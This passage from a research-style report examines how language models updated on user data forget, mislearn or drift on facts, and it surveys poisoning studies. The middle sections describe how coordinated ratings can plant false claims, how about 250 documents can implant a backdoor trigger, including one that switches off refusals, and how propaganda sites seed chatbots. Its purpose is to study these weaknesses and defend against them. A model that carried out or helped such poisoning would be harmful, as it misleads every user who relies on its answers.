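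They also tried distillation, in which one copy of the model is given the fact in its context and a second copy, which isn't, learns to match the first copy's predictions. Accuracy was 13% when the second copy learned from answers written by the first, and 27% or 31%, depending on the version, when it learned from its own answers. Direct training on varied examples remained the best method, but the model still got more than half of the questions wrong.

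A separate experiment tested whether a model's retention of an old fact depends more on how a developer trains that fact or on how they train the new ones. The researchers trained a model on one original fact and then on ten later facts, and repeated this for 24 original facts. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact after all the training.

| Original fact trained from | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
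|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the original fact by 37.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Using them for the original fact changed its later accuracy by −2.4 points, with an interval that includes zero (−9.2 to 4.1). In this setting, a developer could protect a fact by varying the examples used to teach later facts, but not by teaching the fact itself more thoroughly. If the same holds for an assistant, training on many near-identical messages about current news could reduce its accuracy on facts it learned earlier, even if every message is true.

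It is not settled why varied text helps. O'Neill and colleagues point out that 24 steps on one sentence move the weights further overall than 24 steps on varied examples, so varied text may help partly because it makes smaller changes. They also tried to reduce interference directly, with a penalty that steers each new update away from the directions that earlier updates used. Average overlap fell from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical directions. Accuracy on application and composition questions was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, which is no clear improvement. However, the overlap was tiny to begin with, and the penalty covered only the new updates, not the weights that the model started with.

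### What remains of a forgotten fact

In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. O'Neill and colleagues had also tracked the log-probability of one standard sentence stating each fact. In these cases, the model still gave the sentence a much higher probability than before it had learned the fact, and a median of 69% of the gain in log-probability remained. For example, 69% would remain if training had raised the log-probability from −40 to −10 and later facts had lowered it to −19.3.

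Of the model's 327 incorrect responses in these cases, 225 contained material from a fact it had learned later. The new facts seem to have replaced the old ones in its answers without fully erasing them. A developer who checked only the likelihood of the old sentence might therefore conclude that the model had kept a fact that users could no longer get from it.

The evidence for lost access is indirect, because the researchers tracked only one sentence per fact and did not show that the forgotten answers could be recovered. Some of the remaining likelihood could come from the model getting used to strange statements in a familiar format. General damage to the model could also have caused the failures. Even after training on twenty facts from varied examples, the model's score on 100 unrelated test items fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. It still answered 77.4% of application and composition questions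 when the relevant fact was put back in its prompt, which is one reason to keep changeable facts in the context.

### Larger updates on ordinary web text

O'Neill and colleagues used a severe test, in which each update consisted of a single fact and most facts contradicted what the model had learned before. Updating on ordinary web pages seems to do less damage. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six models with 1 to 8 billion weights on educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff, the date its original training data ends. Their main set contained 6 billion tokens. They asked the models questions drawn from daily news and counted how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. These are the results for true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff, as percentages of all such questions.

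| Model | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | +16.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | +7.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | +7.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | +3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | −2.5 |

Four of the six models became more accurate about the past, but every model lost correct answers to at least 8% of the questions. Average accuracy can therefore improve while many individual answers change from right to wrong. Some of these changes are probably noise, since a model guessing between "true" and "false" will often switch by chance. On multiple-choice questions about the same period, the losses were smaller, at 1.6–11.7%. Gains and losses rose together across 191 comparisons, with roughly 0.6 correct answers lost for each one gained.

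General benchmark scores were a poor indicator of factual losses. When Öncel and colleagues increased the training step size for Gemma-3-1B, its average score on general tasks kept rising at step sizes that had already reduced its accuracy on the news questions.

The mild overall result depends on the data. Only about 30–40% of the web addresses in the new collections had never appeared in an earlier one, so much of the update repeated older material. This overlap had the same effect as replay, the practice of mixing old data into new training. The repeated pages were kept on purpose because removing them lowered the data set's quality. A stream of recent user messages would contain much less of this protective repetition, particularly about subjects that users had not discussed recently.

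Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested replay over a much longer series. They trained models of up to 3 billion weights on 114 monthly web collections, in order from 2013 to 2024, and compared each model's loss on older pages with that of a model trained on all the months together. With new data alone, the average loss per token was 0.082 higher. When older months made up half of each update, the difference shrank to 0.007. Even without replay, the models forgot facts from Wikipedia less than web text in general, perhaps because later web pages kept restating those facts. This suggests that a well-known fact is more likely to survive an update than an island's timetable, which few other pages mention.

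### Spillover into unrelated answers

A model can also apply a new fact where it does not belong. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024) gave early examples using five absurd claims, each in 200 wordings. One claim was that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. After training on it, a model with 8 billion weights also used "79" for the running speed of mammals, the distance they travelled and their DNA content. Sensible passages containing the same unusual words caused less of this spillover, and so did randomly jumbled passages.

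The absurd claims also lasted, and the model could still fill in some of the unusual words after 10,000 further training steps without seeing the claim again. (The abstract gives "tens of thousands" of steps, more than the results describe.) Two differences may explain why forgetting was rapid in the Zorvathine study but not here. The test here was to complete a familiar passage, which is closer to reciting a fact than to using it. The later training here also consisted of ordinary instructions and answers instead of more invented facts. The weight changes from the absurd claims and from this ordinary training were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.003, where 1 means the same direction. By the approximation given earlier, such updates should interfere very little.

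A larger study followed from Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They trained models separately on 1,320 short texts, each containing one of twelve keywords for a colour, place, job or food. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also suggested vermilion for polluted water, sand and human skin. The researchers measured this effect, which they call priming, as

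S = average over unrelated prompts of p_after(keyword | prompt) / p_before(keyword | prompt)

A ratio can exaggerate the practical effect, since a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a ratio of 100 but still hardly ever appears. In the vermilion case, however, the word did appear in the model's answers.

The best predictor of spillover among the measures the researchers tried was the probability that the model assigned to the keyword in its text before training. Spillover usually occurred when this probability was below about one in a thousand, with very little above that threshold. The pattern held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models, and appeared after as few as three showings of a text, spaced 20 training steps apart. Because the probability reflects how surprising the keyword is, not whether the text is false, true news could have the same effect.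 A correct report that a ferry now leaves from an unlikely port might make a model more likely to name that port in answers about other ferries.

When the researchers put the texts in the models' context instead of training on them, the link between surprise and spillover was much weaker. They also found two ways to reduce spillover during training. Rewriting a text so that it led up to the surprising word in smaller steps cut the median spillover score by 75% in PaLM-2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes cut the score by 96% in PaLM-2 and left the model's memory of the text largely intact. Nobody yet knows why the second method works. The experiments mostly involved one new text at a time, so it is unclear how either method would perform in an assistant that learned thousands of facts a day.

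### Facts that change with time

Some old answers should disappear. When a country elects a new president, articles naming the old one go out of date, though they were correct when written. *TiMoE* (2025) points out that ordinary pre-training mixes text from all periods, which makes it hard for a model to distinguish what was true from what is still true. If the training text carries no dates, the model's probabilities follow the mix of periods, as they did with Paris and Marseille. If two thirds of the articles about an office come from the previous holder's term, the model will tend to give that person a probability of two thirds. It would give the same probability if the other third of the articles were lies rather than updates. Only the dates of two claims show whether they contradict each other or one updates the other.

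Replay makes this problem harder because it brings back outdated statements along with those that are still true. In experiments by Li and colleagues, replay improved predictions of the documentation for NumPy, an established programming library, but worsened them for PyTorch, a newer library whose documentation could not have appeared in the older web pages.

Models can connect facts with dates when the text supplies the dates. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tests models by listing three US presidents with the years they took office and asking for the next one. Llama-3.2-3B named all five presidents elected before its cutoff but missed the one elected afterwards. GPT-2, a much older model, answered "George W." for both 2020 and 2024, so a missing update can produce an old name instead of "I don't know." *Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues,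 2025) identifies attention heads (components that move information between words) that help models recall facts tied to a year. Disabling these heads impaired answers about such facts but not about timeless ones.

One remedy is to put a date on each training text. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) traces this approach to Dhingra and colleagues, who added timestamps to the training task in 2022. Other researchers use the model itself to separate periods. TiMoE trains on separate time segments, and *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a series with one checkpoint for every year from 1999 to 2024. A yearly checkpoint limits the information a model can contain, but it does not date individual claims. Li and colleagues trained on their 114 collections in date order and left timestamping the documents to future work, so their results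 do not show whether timestamps would help at that scale.

A model also needs today's date and must apply it consistently. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) compared the year a model gives when asked with the year at which it switches from "was" to "is" or "will" after a phrase such as "In 2025 there". They trained a version of OLMo2-1B to read the current year from its instructions, then tested it with 351 years. The model gave the correct year in 94.6% of cases, but its switch in tense moved to that year in only 1.7%. The highest rate among the other models tested was 53.3%. Using the right tense is a different task from naming office-holders, but the researchers also found no clear current year in the models' factual answers. An assistant might therefore give today's date correctly but name a president who has since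 left office.

Training text is also hard to date, because a crawler may save a page years after the claim on it was written. User messages have precise dates, but they can also repeat old claims. Someone who writes today that the ferry does not run on Sundays may have read this morning's notice or may be remembering last winter's timetable.

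## How coordinated users could plant a false claim

A user who is mistaken about the ferry timetable usually sends one message, but someone who wants the assistant to give everyone else the wrong timetable can send hundreds and choose which of its replies to praise. How much this changes the shared weights depends on what the developer trains on, how many accounts take part and how soon anyone notices.

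### What accounts control

A user with an ordinary account decides what to type and how to react to the replies. The developer chooses which conversations to train on and what else goes into the training set. If the developer trains on users' messages, an attacker can write the false claim directly, but if it trains only on the model's replies, the attacker first has to get the model to state the claim.

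Using many accounts adds volume, but the main advantage is that the accounts look independent. A developer can limit how much any one account contributes, but 500 accounts that send one message each look like 500 separate people. Several writers will also word a claim in different ways. Judging by Slocum and colleagues' results, this variety would make the claim affect more of a model's reasoning than 500 copies of one sentence would.

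Coordinated groups already use chatbots to write content for other platforms. RBC-Ukraine's *Російський слід у ChatGPT* describes a set of Russian ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI blocked. Their operators had the model write comments and posts, and the article mentions no attempt to influence its training.

Frequent updates help attackers. If a company trains once a year, staff may have months to find a campaign before it affects the weights. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, a campaign that staff discover after three days could already have influenced 14 updates. Attackers can also test each new checkpoint to see whether the model has learned the claim, then adjust their messages. Each update covers fewer conversations, so 200 coordinated messages make up a larger share of it. Once the model begins to repeat the claim unprompted, other users who don't know it is false may approve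 it too.

### Planting a claim with ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker who can only write prompts and rate replies could plant a false claim in a language model. Developers have had reasons to consider ratings low-risk: one person's votes should have little effect among everyone else's, preference training seems to change a model's tone more than its knowledge, and a user can't dictate the reply.

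In outline, the attacker leads the model to state the claim in some of its replies and approves those. Training on these approvals can then change the answers to plain questions that other people ask. The main experiments used a training method called KTO, which needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each reply. Its loss for one rated reply is

1 − σ(f · β · (r − z))

Here f is +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval, and r is the log-probability of the reply under the current weights minus its log-probability under the starting checkpoint. The term z measures how far the model as a whole has moved from that checkpoint, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. When a user approves a reply, training lowers the loss by raising r, which makes the reply more probable.

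Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights. In the basic set-up, the simulated attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 rated replies, and a public collection represented honest users. The false claims were about two invented animals, the "wag" and the "drizzle", and four pieces of economic news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. In a further test, the attacker tried to make the model write code that skips a security check.

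| Task after training | Attacker's examples | False or unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two statements about an invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65% (5% before) |
| Choose between two statements about the news | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7% (34% before) |
| Choose between two statements about the news | 100 beside 10,000 honest ones | 73% (34% before) |
| Write code for a given task | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
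| Answer an open question about an animal or the news | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Back to the model's earlier answers |
| Answer an open question about an animal or the news | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

The multiple-choice results show that a few hundred ratings can change which statement a model prefers. Random guessing between two statements gives a 50% error rate, so the 51% from the weaker version of the attack means the model showed almost no preference between the statements about wags. The error rate reached 65% when the attacker's messages were closer to the later test question. In the news test, the error rate was already 34% at the start, so the model's preference for the true statements was weak, as one would expect for events it had no information about. General ability barely changed in any of these runs, so an ordinary benchmark would not have alerted the developer.

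The attack largely failed to plant false facts in answers to open questions, which are what people mostly ask assistants. Even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings came from the attacker, the model returned to its earlier answers. False claims appeared only when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, and then in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues call that experiment preliminary. No campaign could expect to supply half of a large assistant's feedback on all subjects. The attack on code was more effective, perhaps because the model could already write unsafe code, whereas a wag was new to it.

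A comparison run suggests why the model didn't learn the false facts. In this run, the hypothetical attacker had direct access to the training set and inserted plain questions with false answers, again as 10% of 2,000 examples. The model then chose the false statement 97% of the time and gave it in 93% of open answers. Preference training can therefore implant a fact thoroughly, but an outsider has to work through contrived conversations, whose effect carries over only partly to ordinary questions.

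The result also depends on the training method. Under DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, false choices reached 11% and false open answers 5%. That 11% is far below the 51–65% under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues describe the effects as comparable. Still, the DPO result shows that the weakness occurs under more than one loss function.

No one ran the attack on a commercial training pipeline. The researchers found that GPT-5, a much stronger model, could be led to state a planted claim in about 43% of replies, but they could not train it on the results. A company may filter ratings, combine them with the judgements of paid reviewers or use them only to train a separate scoring model, and any of these steps could weaken or prevent the attack. The study covered six claims and one coding flaw. Its honest ratings were about other subjects, so nobody in the simulation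 told the model that wags do not exist.

### Whether the number or the share of false examples matters

An attack that needs a fixed share of the training data becomes harder as data sets grow, but one that needs a fixed number of examples does not, and it may even become easier because the attacker has more places to put them. The evidence so far is mixed, partly because researchers have planted different things.

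In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave the strongest evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight one.

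The pattern also held in later stages of training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

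These experiments planted trigger-dependent behaviour rather than facts. A poisoned model behaves normally until someone types the trigger phrase, which a traveller asking about the ferry will never do. News reports have blurred this difference. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech article on Russian propaganda, cites the work as showing that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, did not check whether these would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and left open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. In one experiment, the trigger's effect slowly faded as training on clean text continued.

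Implanting a false fact seems to take more documents than implanting a trigger. Slocum and colleagues usually needed 8 to 40 times as many documents to implant plausible false claims as the 250 that sufficed for a trigger. The comparison is rough because the models and training methods differed. Tian and Rizoiu, however, needed only 100 passages to implant a rumour about arson in very small models.

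In the best-known study of false facts in pre-training data, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of The Pile, a public training collection, with medical misinformation. Replacing just 0.001% of tokens made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as models trained on the unaltered data on the usual medical benchmarks. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the result for vaccines, where replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 generated articles, which cost US$5, increased harmful content by 4.8%.

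According to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, more than 10% of answers contained wrong information when misinformation made up 0.01% of the data, and more than 7% were harmful at 0.001%. Some of these answers would have been bad without an attack, because models trained on clean data also make medical errors. Even so, cutting the share of false text tenfold removed well under half of the bad answers.

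When Alber and colleagues estimated the cost of attacking a larger model, they assumed that the poisoned share of the training data would have to stay the same. They calculated that attacking a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, costing less than US$100 in total. If the near-constant number from the trigger experiments applied, 250 documents would be enough. No one has tested either figure on a model of that size, and the two refer to different kinds of attack.

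Much of the disagreement disappears once one asks what the rest of the training data is about. Suppose an update contains F false examples of a claim, T true ones and N examples about other things. Adding up the approximation used earlier for a single training step, the log-likelihood difference D between the true and the false answer changes by roughly

ΔD ≈ η(T·b − F·a + N·c)

where a and b are the average push from a false and a true example, and c is the average effect of an unrelated one. If unrelated examples hardly affect the claim, c is close to zero and the size of the data set drops out. With a trigger phrase that nobody else uses, T is zero as well, which leaves only the number of poisoned documents. For the capital of France, T is enormous, and what counts is how F compares with T. That is a share, but a share of the statements about France's capital and not of the whole data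 set.

This is only a sketch, because a and b change as the model learns, and long training on other text can gradually erase a claim. But it fits most of the results. Churina and colleagues varied the proportion of true and false statements about the same facts and found that it mattered. Hillel and colleagues found that absolute number mattered more than proportion. They suggest the same reason, that honest feedback on other subjects does little to cancel a consistent false signal.

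For continual training, the sketch implies that a large volume of user messages protects a fact only if enough of them are about that fact. If ten accounts each sent 20 false messages about the ferry, the false messages would outnumber 20 correct ones ten to one, whether the update held ten thousand other messages or ten million. Of these studies, however, only the ratings experiment held the number of false statements about a fact constant while adding unrelated text, so the prediction is untested at the scale of a deployed assistant.

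### Tay

People often cite Tay, a chatbot Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016, as proof that users can corrupt a model that learns from them. Tay wrote in the voice of a young American. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft suspended it, and some were racist and antisemitic. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability within the first 24 hours.

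It is much less clear what Tay learned. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016) reported that users had produced some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat their words. Repeating text on request requires no learning, since the words are already in the context. Other tweets were Tay's own, and Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw. In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson said that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which could refer to these requests or to something more.

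The public record doesn't show what produced the offensive tweets that nobody dictated to Tay. They could have come from notes stored on each user, from the data Microsoft used before the launch, or from weights that changed during the day. The popular account, that Twitter taught Tay to be a racist within a day, comes partly from Microsoft's own advertising. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the product's website, "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and adds that Tay had apparently learned too much, too fast. But the website also promised a more personalised experience, which a company can provide by storing notes on each user without changing the model's weights.

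Tay is good evidence that a coordinated group can find a weakness in a public chatbot within hours, faster than its maker can respond. It is weak evidence about training on user messages. It provides no evidence about shared facts, because the scandal was over abuse rather than false answers to factual questions.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Centrum.cz puts its output at more than 3.6 million articles a year, most of which no human has ever read. Researchers suspect that the articles are meant for the software that collects text for search engines and language models, a tactic they call LLM grooming. The network uses web pages instead of user accounts, but it is the largest real-world attempt to feed chatbots coordinated false claims.

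Leaked documents provide direct evidence that Russian propagandists have such aims. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises the documents, which Bloomberg obtained from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. They include a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The plan is not evidence that the method works, and estimates of its effectiveness differ widely.

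Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) warned about a Moscow-based network in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, written for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They questioned ten chatbots about 15 false claims from the network, according to Shumlianskyi (2025) in *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda*. A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, sent 13 prompts to four chatbots from locations in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each prompt to account for chance variation in the answers.

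More audits followed in 2026, several of them about Russian propaganda or false news in general. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers ten false claims on topics in the news. The British think tank Demos studied claims from a single sanctioned Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports the results. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because Kremlin-aligned sites promote them and mainstream media hardly cover them.

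| Audit | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 claims from the Pravda network, 10 chatbots | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts on the network's claims, 416 answers | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited the network |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims in the news, 11 chatbots | More than 28% repeated the claim |
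| Demos, July 2026, in InternetUA | Claims of one Russian outlet, 5 models, 3,000 answers | About one in six supported the claim; 52% refuted it |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little mainstream coverage, 128 answers from each of 2 models | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |

The choice of questions explains much of the variation in results. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that the company asks about each claim in three ways: neutrally, with a leading question, and in the role of a malicious user. The last two are more likely than a neutral question to produce a false answer. Alyukov and colleagues object that the March 2025 report did not publish all its prompts, and that it counted answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

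An audit's results depend just as much on what it counts as repeating a claim. When Claude repeated a claim in GDI's test, it presented the claim as true 28% of the time, and Mistral did so 48% of the time. These are about 20% and 34% of all answers, well below the headline figure of 70%. Some of the other answers that repeated a claim accurately attributed it to Russia's defence ministry and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Mistral was also inconsistent when asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Its answers ranged from finding no evidence of this to stating it as fact.

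Alyukov and colleagues attribute the false answers they found to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 answers that cited the network came from narrow questions, 14 taken from NewsGuard's audit and 20 written to match obscure stories on the network's sites. Only four of the 34 used those sites to support a false claim. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite the network mainly because better sources are lacking, and that users with ordinary questions will seldom come across it. Their sample is small and they collected it on one day, so the 5% figure is rough, but later evidence agrees with the pattern. Centrum.cz reports that the German broadcaster NDR counted more than 800,000 articles on the network's German site over three years, but found chatbots citing the network in only two of 30 queries.

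However, data voids and deliberate manipulation can go together. An invented event is a data void from the start. Reputable media have no reason to report that something did not happen, so whoever invents the story can be the only source on it for a while. The Decoder describes a test from August 2025 in which six of ten chatbots repeated a made-up story that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

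Newer chatbots may also be getting better at this. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions on false claims that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some of the AI summaries at the top of search results called for more caution. These claims were prominent enough for researchers to have recorded them, whereas GDI's much worse results came from subjects almost nobody else had covered.

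None of these audits shows that the network changed any model's weights. The chatbots could search the web, and Sadeghi and Blachez describe an attack on the data that chatbots retrieve. Many of the claims were only weeks or months old, too recent to have been in a model's original training data. Removing a false page from the search index would therefore correct many of these answers, as the section on keeping changeable facts outside the weights discusses. Continual training could make such errors last longer. A chatbot might repeat a false story from a web page, and a user might approve the answer. If the developer then trains on that conversation, the story can enter the weights and remain there after the page is gone.

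## How models trained on different audiences could drift apart

Groups of users could end up with different facts even if nobody plants a falsehood. People choose different assistants and give feedback on the one they use. If each developer trains on its own users' feedback, the assistants may drift apart, and the differences may affect which one people choose next. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) calls this loop the centrifugal alignment spiral.

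For the spiral to start, users' politics must affect which model they choose, and feedback from different audiences must create lasting differences between the models. Users must also notice these differences and choose models based on them. Törnberg and colleagues present evidence on the first two conditions and simulate what would happen if all three held.

### Choosing a model by its politics

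In a companion experiment, 1,884 people in the United States rated answers from four AI systems and later chose one of the systems for a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the paid one, so paying people for accuracy did not remove it.

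71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four models. The paper's parameters imply return rates of about 77% for participants who saw brand names and 65% for those who saw neutral labels, so brand loyalty explains only part of the pattern. People may also return to a model because its answers were good.

Politics can also influence which assistant people ask to check a fact. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, a 2026 study of models that did or did not match users' politics, people could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot. Most liberals (88.8%) and moderates (75.4%) chose the left-leaning bot, while most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one. Each bot's accuracy depended partly on which web sources the researchers let it use. Choosing an assistant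 for its politics can therefore affect which facts a person receives, even before training on feedback changes the model's weights.

### Opposite feedback for identical models

To test the effect of feedback, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on simulated users. One copy's audience was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other's was the reverse. The questions came from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center opinion surveys that records how each party's supporters answered.

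For each of 500 training questions, the model wrote eight replies, each choosing one of the survey's answers. Simulated Democrats preferred the reply with the answer most popular among real Democrats and rejected the one with the least popular answer. Simulated Republicans did the same with Republican answers. Fifty simulated users judged the replies to each question. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each party's preferences using DPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They tested both copies on 160 new questions that strongly divided the parties.

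| Model | Different answers after stronger training | Different answers after lighter training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | Not tested |

The figures for stronger training are averages over five runs. For every model, the copy trained on the Democratic audience chose answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats in all five runs. If the direction were random, a given model would show this pattern in all five runs once in 32 times. The lighter training went through the data once instead of twice, with steps a third of the size, so the amount of divergence depends heavily on how strongly a developer trains on feedback.

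Two copies trained on the same feedback might also differ by chance, but the main experiment did not include such a pair. A smaller experiment, using a model with half a billion weights, gives some idea of how large this effect is. The researchers replaced increasing shares of each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. Divergence fell from 31.9% with separate feedback to 16.9% when half of it was pooled and 3.8% when all of it was. With full pooling, both copies learned from the same population, so the remaining differences were probably mostly chance. They are about as large as the differences after lighter training, which suggests that chance explains much of those too. This comparison is rough because the model and settings differed, and the researchers ran each pooling condition only once.

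In the same small model, divergence grew from 20.6% to 32.9% as the number of simulated users per question rose from 10 to 50, with the questions and political mix unchanged. Repeated feedback can therefore make models diverge even if users' views do not become more extreme.

The effect can also spread to subjects that the feedback did not cover. When the researchers left a whole policy area, such as foreign policy, out of the feedback and tested the models only on that area, the Qwen copies still differed on 33.7–39.8% of questions, depending on the prompt format. For Mistral, the differences followed party lines reliably only on economic and welfare questions. For GPT-OSS, the political direction of the differences varied with the subject and the prompt.

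### When differences feed back into choice

The simulation connects choice and training. It has 5,000 users with fixed political positions from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and four models that start near the centre. In each round, a user at position x is more likely to choose a model at position z if it has a high value of

U = −α|x − z| + ρ·r

where r is 1 if the user chose that model in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The number α measures how much political fit matters, and ρ measures the pull of habit. Each model then moves according to

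new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

where f is the average feedback from its users. A larger η makes the model follow its audience more closely, and a larger λ pulls it back towards the centre.

In the main scenario, a model that started slightly to the left attracted more left-leaning users, whose feedback moved it further left. The models' final positions correlated at 0.974 with their starting positions, so small accidental differences at the start largely determined where each model ended up. When the researchers shuffled the feedback between models without changing which model each user chose, most of the divergence disappeared.

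This scenario's assumptions favour the spiral. It uses α = 4, but the choice experiment does not measure α directly, because the same gap between the parties could mean that people care a lot about small differences between models or a little about large ones. The observed gaps correspond to an α of about 1.0, 2.0, 2.1 or 4.0, depending on how far apart users are assumed to see the models.

A rough calculation from the two equations shows why this matters. If habit plays no role, a small difference between models grows only when

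0.41α > 1 + λ/η

where 0.41 is the users' average distance from the centre. With the main scenario's values, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, α must exceed about 2.9, so only the highest of the four estimates would start the spiral. With the weaker response measured after lighter training, α would have to exceed about 3.8. Törnberg and colleagues likewise find plausible scenarios on both sides of the threshold, and habit can tip a borderline case into divergence.

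The simulated users also ignore price and quality and never change their views. A round does not represent a fixed amount of time, so the simulation cannot predict how quickly real models would diverge. If each update had the same effect as a simulated round, a developer that updated its model daily would reach the equivalent of the simulation's 100 rounds in just over three months. Nobody has tested whether people would notice the differences that the training experiments produced, or switch models because of them.

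### From opinions to checkable facts

The main limitation here is that the survey questions are about opinions and policy. If one model's answer on gun laws is more popular with Democrats and another's with Republicans, neither has lost a shared fact. Any claim that the same process would make models disagree about checkable facts is an extrapolation.

For many facts, it seems doubtful that models trained on different audiences would drift apart. Democrats and Republicans who want to catch the Sunday ferry both need the correct timetable, and both will complain if a model's error makes them miss it. Ratings also seem to be a weak way to teach facts, since Hillel and colleagues' simulated attack largely failed to plant falsehoods in open answers.

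Facts that favour one political side are more exposed to drift. Supporters of one party might approve answers that repeat the Australian arson rumour, while supporters of another approve answers that reject it, and each developer would see satisfied users. Researchers could test this directly by training the same paired models on feedback sorted by users' politics and comparing the log-likelihood difference on disputed but checkable claims. The OpinionQA experiments do not include such a test.

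### One model with different answers for different users

Two people can also get different answers from the same weights when the model has learned to use clues about the user in its context. Pooling everyone's feedback into one model would therefore not necessarily solve the problem.

Törnberg and colleagues trained models on an equal mix of Democratic and Republican preferences, with each example labelled by the user's party. Changing the party label in the prompt then changed Mistral's answer on about 19–24% of new questions, but Qwen's on only 3–4%. GPT-OSS gave less consistent results. In the main experiment, Mistral had diverged least between audiences and Qwen most. This hints that adapting to individual users might make separate models less likely to diverge, but the evidence is tentative because each model was run only once.

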